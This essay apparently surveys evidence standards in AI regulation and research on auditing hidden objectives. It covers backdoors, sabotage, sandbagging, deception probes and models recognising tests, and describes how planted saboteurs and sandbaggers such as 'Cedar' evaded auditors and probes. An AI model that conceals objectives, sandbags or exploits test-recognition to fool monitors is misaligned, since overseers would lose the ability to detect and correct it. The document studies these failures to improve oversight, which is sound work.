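The colours do not depend only on Aᵢ, although they should, because Vᵢ follows one rule and so should be the same for every text. In five rows, the accepted evidence is the same mixture of behavioural and documentary evidence, but four are amber and one, SB 53, is red. In eight amber rows, the accepted evidence is behavioural alone, the lowest step on the scale. Verifiers who can query a model have reached that step, so these eight rows should be green under the definition.

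A different rule in the paper's appendix explains part of this. It bases the colour on whether a verifier with the assumed access could reproduce the claim. Under that rule, SB 53 can be red even though verifiers can get much of the evidence it accepts, because that evidence would not settle the claim. But Article 55 of the EU AI Act has the same access level and concerns risks at least as broad, so it should presumably be red too.

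The appendix's rule, which judges the evidence against the claim, is better than the formal definition. Under the formal definition, a law that accepted a signed letter from the chief executive as proof of safety would have no gap, because any auditor can obtain the letter. However, the appendix's rule only works if the coder has read the claim correctly.

Seth and Sankarapu checked four of the 21 rows against primary text: Article 55, SB 53, AI Verify and China's interim measures on generative AI. For the rest, they relied on secondary sources and official summaries. They invite others to replicate the coding but do not report using a second coder.

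The study still made errors about SB 53 after the check against primary text. It lists the civil penalties as removed, but they are in the codified section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), and apply even to a developer that breaks its own framework. The penalties did shrink from those in SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final bill for California legislators, puts the maximum under SB 1047 at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for repeat offences.

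AGORA's copy of SB 53 also has no clause requiring the absence of hidden objectives. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could comply while admitting that it has no test for hidden objectives. Legislators did have deception in mind, since the committee justifies the confidential summaries of internal-use risk by quoting an expert report's warning that capable systems may learn to deceive. They responded by requiring developers to report on that risk, but not to prove that it is absent.

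### Fragile assurance

The paper's other main idea is sounder because it doesn't depend on a scale. Seth and Sankarapu call a developer's safety claim, even a true one, "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring it from the test results.

The two defects have different remedies. OpenAI's claim to have fixed the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 was fragile because AISI could not properly test the final version, and better access would have solved that problem. A claim that a model has no hidden objective can be fragile even if many laboratories rerun the developer's behavioural tests and get identical results. More queries wouldn't help, and the auditor would need a different kind of evidence or a more modest claim.

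### Why weak evidence persists

Seth and Sankarapu blame three pressures for the gap. Companies want to release models quickly, governments want their own country's industry to stay competitive, and everyone finds it easier to work with what is easy to measure. All three favour a quick test of outputs over a slow and possibly inconclusive study of a model's internals, even if nobody coordinates them. Once one law accepts such tests, the drafters of the next are likely to copy the standard. Seth and Sankarapu call the combined effect an "incentive gradient".

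This is an inference. Seth and Sankarapu don't measure any of the pressures, and they describe the cycle as a reason to expect the gap to persist, not as a proven cause. Much of their supporting evidence consists of changes in emphasis. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the international summits went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", and researchers at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the institutional changes had separate causes and that Anthropic's work on model internals runs counter to the trend. A new name is weak evidence in any case, and the UK institute has continued to test unreleased models since its name changed.

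The drafting of SB 53 provides better evidence for a simpler claim, that industry opposition can weaken checks, as it clearly did here. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that the bill's author accepted to answer opponents. He dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted assessments of internal-use risk from public disclosure. Trade groups still called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error. These changes don't show that anyone preferred behavioural tests because they were easy.

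Later rules only partly fit Seth and Sankarapu's theory. Illinois copied California's definitions and most of its evidence requirements, as they would expect, but added a compulsory audit. The European Commission's July 2026 regulation provides for full white-box access, which is harder to explain as an inherited standard.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) offers another explanation, one that doesn't depend on political incentives. It reviews 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and how safety measures fail. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that when developers train or select models against a measure, the score can improve while the property it stands for does not. They cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning the best models scored so close together that small differences meant little. They don't claim that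 all such failures have a single cause. If they are right, a type of evidence can become less reliable after a law adopts it, even if the drafters chose well. Seth and Sankarapu's green rating for bounded claims may then be too generous, because a test can settle a claim about bias only while it still measures bias.

### The case that the gap is by design

Regulators may also have deliberately asked for less than proof. Nobody can currently prove that a model has no hidden objective. If a law required it, officials would have to keep every advanced model off the market or accept inadequate evidence. They can enforce a law about process, because they can check whether a company ran the test it promised, hid a result or failed to report an incident. Food inspectors similarly check a cannery's temperature records instead of opening every tin.

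California's legislators were given reasons of this kind. The working group whose report shaped SB 53 drew a parallel with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. A rule against concealment requires honest records and people to read them, but it doesn't require a theory of what happens inside a model. The law's findings also present incident reports as a way for the government to monitor dangerous capabilities as they emerge, which would give legislators more evidence if they later want stricter duties. Auditors were also in short supply. In an earlier analysis of the bill, also called *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that compulsory audits would not begin until 2030, to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

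Seth and Sankarapu raise this reading themselves and accept much of it. They agree that accountable process is adequate for bounded claims, but reply that for catastrophic risks "the statutory text claims more than the process accountability produces." They also doubt comparisons with aviation and medical devices, because engineers understand fairly well how those fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. The same objection applies to the cannery, because its inspector knows what temperature makes the food safe, while nobody knows which test records would indicate that a model has no hidden objectives.

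Their reply about statutory text doesn't work for SB 53, which makes no such claim. It is stronger against the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories have to justify their view that the remaining risk from loss of control is acceptable. The by-design reading can explain why California's law demands no proof about a model's internals, but not why it requires no independent check of a developer's process. The audits planned for 2030 would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the bill's author gave them up to satisfy its opponents.

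Seth and Sankarapu say any one of three developments within two or three years would persuade them that the gap is temporary. Evaluators might routinely catch hidden objectives before release with behavioural tests alone. Trials might show that evidence from a model's internals is no better than good behavioural tests at telling an aligned model from a sophisticated misaligned one. Or oversight bodies might accept evidence about process as sufficient for catastrophic-risk claims under the texts now coded red.

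Only successful behavioural tests would clearly mean that the gap was closing. If evidence from models' internals turned out to be no better, deeper access would not help much and the gap might be permanent. If oversight bodies came to accept evidence about process, it could be because that evidence had become convincing or because they had lowered their standards. Even a good record with behavioural tests would be hard to interpret, because evaluators cannot count the hidden objectives they miss.

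## What tests of a model's outputs can prove in principle

An auditor who runs 1,000 tests on a model and sees no failures can put an upper bound on how often the model fails, but cannot conclude that it never does. Suppose the model fails in a fraction p of uses, and each test is an independent draw from those uses. The model then passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 tests.

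After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.3 per cent, or up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Drug-safety specialists use the same bound for side effects that no trial patient suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the bound can make a side effect look more common than it is. But an average over all uses is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

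Testers need very large samples to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) presents the calculations for several test sets, including AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts produce no failure | Clean tests needed to exclude that rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
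| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A modest test is informative about common failures but much less so about rare ones. If a model's failure rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, 520 prompts without a failure shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1 per cent or 0.05 per cent, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

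These figures assume independent tests, but people often write test prompts as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts are worth about 290 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 per cent. (This is the standard correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation.)

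A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) observes that testers often take a single answer per prompt, and argues that even hundreds are probably too few to know how prone a model is to misbehave. When *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 answers per prompt, the estimated failure rates started near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats. Published results can obscure this variation. For its older model Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, as Kaur points out, and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were that harmful, which is the rate users would want to know because they receive individual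 responses.

Testers can estimate how often a rare event happens with fewer runs by splitting it into stages. Suppose a model has to get through three stages to sabotage a project, and gets through each stage it reaches about 1% of the time. It would then complete the sabotage in about one in a million runs. That is too rare to measure by waiting for it to happen, but several thousand runs started from each stage would give a reasonable estimate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies a version of this idea to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in steps. The testers have to know the stages in advance and be able to put the model into a realistic intermediate situation.

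All these numbers apply only to uses that resemble the tests. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks, and most users are not attacking anything, so this difference does not make them bad benchmarks. But there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Without an argument connecting the tests to actual use, a clean result puts no limit on failures in use, because all the failures could come from inputs that the tests almost never include.

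### When a pass changes nothing

More tests reduce statistical uncertainty, but they may not help with a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. A safe model always passes the audit, and a model with the objective passes with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model that has passed has the objective is

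0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9).

If concealment always works, q is 1 and the probability stays at 10 per cent, so the auditor has learned nothing. If the hiding model passes 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 9.1 per cent, and if it passes only 10 per cent of the time, to 1.1 per cent. People who disagree about the value of behavioural audits may therefore accept the same mathematics but differ on how often concealment would succeed.

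Repeating the audit helps if the repetitions are independent. A model that passes each one 90 per cent of the time would pass twenty in a row only 12 per cent of the time, and the auditor's estimate would fall from 10 per cent to 1.3 per cent. But a model that recognises every audit by the same cue will pass the twentieth for the same reason as the first, so the last nineteen add almost no evidence.

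Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the extreme case as a theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. It assumes that testers observe only a finite set of interactions, that a model's behaviour can depend on cues correlated with testing, and that there are two possible models that behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to those interactions can tell the two models apart.

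The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The theorem still establishes that a bigger sample of the same interactions would not help. It does not establish how likely a real model is to be such a perfect imitator, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional. Ordinary fine-tuning has produced a crude version, a small Llama model that complied when a prompt openly signalled a test and diverged otherwise.

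This can happen even if the model isn't scheming. In the paper's toy example, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but half the layouts in real use do not. One agent needs the guardrails to find its way and falls in without them. Another takes a dangerous shortcut whenever it detects that they are missing. Both would pass every test, and the results would not show that the agent had a problem or which problem it was.

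Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model can conceal. A model can behave differently in tests and in real use only to the extent that its inputs reveal which situation it is in. Let I be the average information that the inputs carry about this, measured in natural units (nats), and let V be the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any behaviour. Then V is at most √(2I). Making tests look more like real use therefore reduces what a model can hide, whatever its objectives. But testers may have to make I extremely small to prevent a catastrophe, because the inputs carry hardly any information on average if a model misbehaves only after a rare sign that testers could not have faked.

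### Capabilities and the effort to find them

Capability claims are an intermediate case. One success proves that a model has a capability, but the value of a negative result depends on how hard and how skillfully the testers tried to elicit it.

Kaur judges a testing method by two rates, how often it succeeds against a model that has the dangerous property and how often it appears to succeed against a model that doesn't. Suppose a team finds a dangerous capability in 90 per cent of models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the rest. If the team tests a model and finds nothing, the odds that the model has the capability fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence. If the team's false-alarm rate were 85 per cent, finding nothing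 would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so a high success rate for attacks is not enough to make a test informative.

Those rates are illustrative, and testers have to measure their own. To measure the success rate, they need a positive control, which is a model already known to have the capability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests find the capability in them. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much weight to give a report that testers found nothing. Testers can also exaggerate their effort by counting each prompt as a separate attempt. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has made one attempt. A second attempt means starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed.

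Auditors who can fine-tune a model can also train it on the task and see whether the skill appears, which Casper and colleagues describe as a search for dormant capabilities. A capability is easier to bound than an objective partly because testers know what success on a biology task looks like and can reward it, whereas they do not know which hidden objective to look for.

After a negative result, an auditor can report that a team with stated skills, time and access failed to elicit the capability. This is reassuring if likely attackers have fewer resources than the team, but less so if someone might steal the model's weights and work on them for a year, or if better prompting methods appear after the audit.

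### Limits on what deeper access can guarantee

Seth and Sankarapu rate evidence from a model's internals as necessary for claims that it has no hidden objectives, but they don't say this evidence is sufficient. There are also theoretical reasons for caution about relying on it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering its input. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm could later sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

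Their first result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier so that a tester who can query both the original and the altered model has essentially no chance of finding an input on which they differ. The second result covers only models trained with one of two fairly simple methods, but for those, an auditor cannot detect the backdoor even with the complete model and all its training data.

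Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and computer scientists believe, that the auditor has limited computing power, and that the trainer plants the backdoor on purpose. The second result does not cover large language models, and neither shows that ordinary training would produce such a backdoor by accident. A hidden objective that arose by itself would have no secret key protecting it, so white-box auditors might find it much more easily. But white-box auditors cannot guarantee in general that they would find whatever a hostile developer had put in the weights.

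An attacker who can only corrupt the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples is enough to teach the model which inputs trigger the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger rule too. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and defeated the defender. The result applies to reconstructing a trigger rule, not to detecting a backdoor that nobody suspects, because an auditor with no reason for suspicion is unlikely to have labelled examples of triggers.

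Some remedies for backdoors do not require detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training run, including its random numbers, because their white-box backdoors depend on tampering with those numbers. They also analyse adding random noise to a model's inputs, which can disrupt a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs. They show that some backdoors survive a little extra training, so that remedy is not dependable. An auditor worried about a dishonest developer may therefore learn more from checking how the model was made than from studying the finished weights.

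### Whether behavioural safety cases are enough

Regulators in other industries accept evidence with limits like these. Nobody proves that an aircraft cannot crash or that a drug has no fatal side effects. Aviation and medical regulators accept a case that the risk is low enough, based on openly probabilistic evidence. Seth and Sankarapu describe, and then reject, the view that good behavioural tests combined in a safety case likewise give AI regulators enough evidence to make a decision, and that demanding proof of absence holds AI to a standard no other technology meets.

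Regulators can choose how much evidence to require by weighing how bad each kind of mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is safe. A clean result then has to shift the odds in favour of safety by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 per cent from 0.5 per cent takes 915 tests without a failure. Distinguishing 0.01 per cent from 0.005 per cent takes about 92,000, which is expensive but conceivable.

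The tests don't have to be the only evidence. A developer may have good reasons to think, before any testing, that a hidden objective is unlikely. If those reasons justify a starting probability of 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the probability after a pass is at most 0.1 per cent, even if concealment always works. The developer can also build safeguards that are meant to hold even if the model works against them, an approach known as AI control. Testers can then examine the safeguards without having to establish what the model's objectives are.

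Seth and Sankarapu accept most of this for bounded claims. For absence claims, they rely on their point that aviation and medicine have better-understood failure modes. They also answer that control limits risk only while the safeguards work.

The history of medicine weakens the reply about failure modes. Early drug regulators treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and Kaur names thalidomide among the failures that led to larger trials planned in advance. Regulators had not characterised that failure mode beforehand, and they improved drug approval by asking for better evidence, without a complete theory of the human body. When a trial reports no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. AI auditors could ask similar questions about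 a test that finds no problems.

Aviation is a poor precedent for relying on a model's behaviour alone. Engineers certify an aircraft using test flights together with their knowledge of how metal fatigues, calculations of loads and inspections of parts. Although their safety cases are probabilistic, much of the evidence in them resembles what an auditor would learn from a model's internals (white-box access) and documentation, rather than from querying the model.

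Medicine relies heavily on observed outcomes, but a drug does not act differently because it is in a trial. Trial patients may be healthier than later patients, but researchers can study the resulting bias by comparing the two groups. A model that recognises tests may behave differently during them, so the property under investigation may itself bias the results. Drug regulators can also usually learn from the first injuries and withdraw a product. The same approach works for most AI failures, but it cannot prevent a first incident that kills many people.

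A behavioural safety case could support the claim that a model has no hidden objective if the developer had a credible estimate of q, the chance that a model hiding one passes the tests. One way to estimate q is to use positive controls, in which researchers plant hidden objectives in models and count how many the testers miss. If they missed one in ten, a pass would lower the auditor's estimate of the chance that the model has a hidden objective from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The developer would then have to argue that a planted objective is as hard to find as one that arose in training.

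## Experiments on finding hidden properties with different access

In an auditing game, one team of researchers trains a model to misbehave in a hidden way, and another team tries to identify the misbehavior. Auditors' success rates in these games have ranged from about 20% to 100%. Auditors who could see inside the model have not consistently done better than those who could only query it, but being able to fine-tune the model has helped.

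Later games draw on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent, even if the teams were interchangeable. The game also had no harmless decoy models, so it could not measure how often auditors would wrongly flag one.

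### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

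The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining these choices gave four versions of each behaviour.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and an AI grader counted the run as a success if any guess matched. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

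Three of the black-box tools gave the agent more control over what the model wrote. The agent could supply the opening words of the model's reply, have the model continue plain text outside the chat format, or have it write the user's next message. In the most successful versions, a second AI model wrote varied prompts for these tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
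|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Supplied openings, plain-text continuation or user messages | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three tools, with a second model writing the prompts | Black-box | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Here, steering models towards honesty was harmful because they often output false reports of faults, which wasted the agent's time.

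Other white-box tools did better. On the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. With the stronger training, they reduced success by nearly four percentage points.

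The black-box tools did better, but this doesn't show that auditors can do without white-box access. The comparison tests each tool together with the agent using it, and the agent was often the weaker part. For example, one planted behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The researchers gave the agent results from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. The results included features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue. A more capable auditor might have followed it up, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

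Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model in AuditBench. They did help with some models that were sceptical of AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in one run of 16 with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools, and in 14 with another white-box tool, a model trained to describe activations in words. The autoencoder provided real evidence, but an auditor could have obtained it more easily by other means.

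An auditor restricted to an ordinary chat window could not have used the three best tools either. These tools require control over the text the model receives, including parts that a chat service normally adds. A developer can allow this without revealing any of the model's internals, so an agreement for "black-box access" should specify whether the auditor will have this control.

No tool worked well on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Average success was 22.2 per cent. Nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. These figures are somewhat generous, because every model had something to find and the agent had ten guesses. The benchmark does not measure false accusations.

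### A developer looks for its own saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's own usual pre-release audit would detect a Claude model that was trying to harm the company. The Anthropic team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed these with two versions that had no such training.

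An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models in simulated situations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He was more than 97 per cent confident about the saboteurs and gave each innocent model less than a 50 per cent chance of being a saboteur.

On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected incriminating transcripts for the other two, some with explicit statements of intent to sabotage Anthropic, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a summary report and average scores. The human found the evidence by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for worrying behaviour. An outside auditor who received only the summary would probably have cleared two saboteurs, so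 documentary access needs to include the raw records.

The researcher did not need to examine activations, but unlike an outsider, he knew what Anthropic's internal work looks like. That helped because the saboteurs mostly behaved like the innocent models on tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that an auditor would find the two hard to tell apart without data from the relevant kinds of task. An outsider with unlimited queries might use most of them on the wrong tasks.

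The main limit is that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model that only did poor work that looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. In one respect, though, the test was harder than a real audit, because even the innocent models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic releases. If the innocent models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, the automated scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

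### Models that underperform deliberately

Sandbagging means concealing a capability, typically by doing badly on a test of it. It would undermine rules that impose safeguards only when a model scores above a threshold. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that AISI worked on with FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

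One team prepared five models. Two of them performed below their ability on at least one test unless their input contained a signal unknown to the auditors. The other three were harmless, although two of these had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The auditors had all five models' weights. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to query the models and read their activations, but could not train them or use gradients. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models.

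| Model | What it was | Suspicion after phase one | Suspicion after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, so they would have done better on average by tossing a coin. After the first phase they recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. (They probably exaggerated their stated suspicions, because the game required at least 90 per cent for a sandbagger and at most 50 per cent for a harmless model.)

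Black-box methods failed because Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. The auditors also tried many prompts to see which models would suddenly improve, but harmless models sometimes improved more than Cedar. The other team had padded Yew, a small model, to look bigger, so the auditors expected more of it and mistook its real limitations for sandbagging.

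They had done better in an easier practice game, where they caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the harmless models. Those sandbaggers had been trained on examples of a model told to underperform, and their mistakes were more obvious.

In the first phase, white-box access gave the auditors a correct warning about Cedar, but they didn't act on it. Cedar's scores on a deception probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations, were elevated on many tests. But the same kind of probe also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as overusing double negatives, and the auditors couldn't establish when to trust it. They had enough access to suspect Cedar but lacked a method with a known error rate.

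The auditors changed their minds after fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question. Its scores rose too sharply for one example to have taught it the skill. Later analysis found that the same fine-tuning would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it sandbagged, but the auditors had run out of time to try it.

A large improvement still did not prove sandbagging, because training on one example also raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before a capability test, whether or not they can detect it. This is enough for an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, but not for one who needs to know whether the model was hiding something.

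The game had only one team of auditors and ten models, including the practice round, so it cannot provide reliable error rates. Its rules also protected the probes by forbidding training a model to defeat white-box detectors, a restriction a dishonest developer would not have to follow. Sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier or harder to remove than the planted kind.

### How a linear probe works

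The deception probe in that game was a linear probe. For each word or fragment of text that a model processes, the activations in each layer form a vector, h, which is a long list of numbers. To build a probe, researchers collect these vectors from text they have labelled as honest or deceptive. Taylor and colleagues' auditors told each model to pretend to be an honest or dishonest character, then gave it true or false statements.

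The researchers then choose a vector of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. To test a new response, they average the score over its words and flag the response if the average exceeds a threshold. They usually set the threshold using ordinary text, so that they flag only a small, known share of harmless material.

Researchers often report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reported at least 0.998 on clean data from four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes were more accurate on larger models. Their accuracy was no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters,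 reached 70 to 80 per cent on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90 per cent on versions trained to reason.

Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 responses, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

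Probes can also catch far fewer than 95 per cent. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested one on records of AI agents falsifying things while using software tools. It had an AUROC of 0.979, but with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent of the records that contained falsification. Allowing 2 per cent raised this to 56.8 per cent. If these rates applied to the 100,000 responses, the stricter setting would give 19 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent would be right. (This is only a rough comparison, because the experiment counted false alarms on single turns of a conversation and successes on whole records.)

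The experiment was also unusual in that the records came from Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it reprocessed those records. An outsider could do this without access to Gemini's internals. But such a probe can only react to what appears in the record, so it would presumably miss deception that left no trace there.

Rare deception is a bigger problem for someone monitoring individual responses than for an auditor judging a whole model. An auditor can average scores over thousands of responses and compare them with those of a trusted model, so random errors largely cancel out. This is how Cedar stood out. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, so a model that always uses double negatives would still look suspicious.

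Kumar's probes made systematic errors of this kind. Their near-perfect results collapsed when the style of the text changed, and recovered only after the training included varied styles. The probes also transferred poorly between subjects. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general-purpose probe improved on earlier ones by only 0.032 on the same scale. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved results by 0.108. The researchers advise organisations to decide which type of deception worries them and match the probe to it. This advice is more useful for checking a bounded claim than for searching for an unknown objective.

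An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about deception, but not that this information affects the model's behaviour. Researchers can test whether it does with activation patching, in which they copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. AuditBench did not include patching among its tools, so we can't tell from its results how much patching would help an auditor.

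### Models that recognise tests

The planted behaviours mostly did not depend on whether the model thought it was being tested. Behaviour driven by a real hidden objective might, and recent models often recognise tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research in which OpenAI trained two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against covert actions. OpenAI defined covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

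Part of this improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. After the training, their written reasoning showed more awareness of being evaluated. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. On conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, the training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns that it measured this differently and doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

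Apollo had limited access to the models' unedited reasoning for the project. If it had seen only their outputs, it would have observed covert actions fall about thirtyfold, but would have had much less reason to doubt the result.

AISI has since tried to measure test awareness and reduce it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They built a simulation that closely imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and compared its transcripts with records of their own staff using the real tool. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could hardly tell the two apart; the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

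The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily. In their explanations, they often mentioned the sensitive tasks and high stakes, which better simulated tools would not change. Souly and colleagues think this recognition may be partly unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give models such work. They add that it may matter less if real tasks of this kind would arouse the same suspicion, because the model might then behave in the test as it would in reality.

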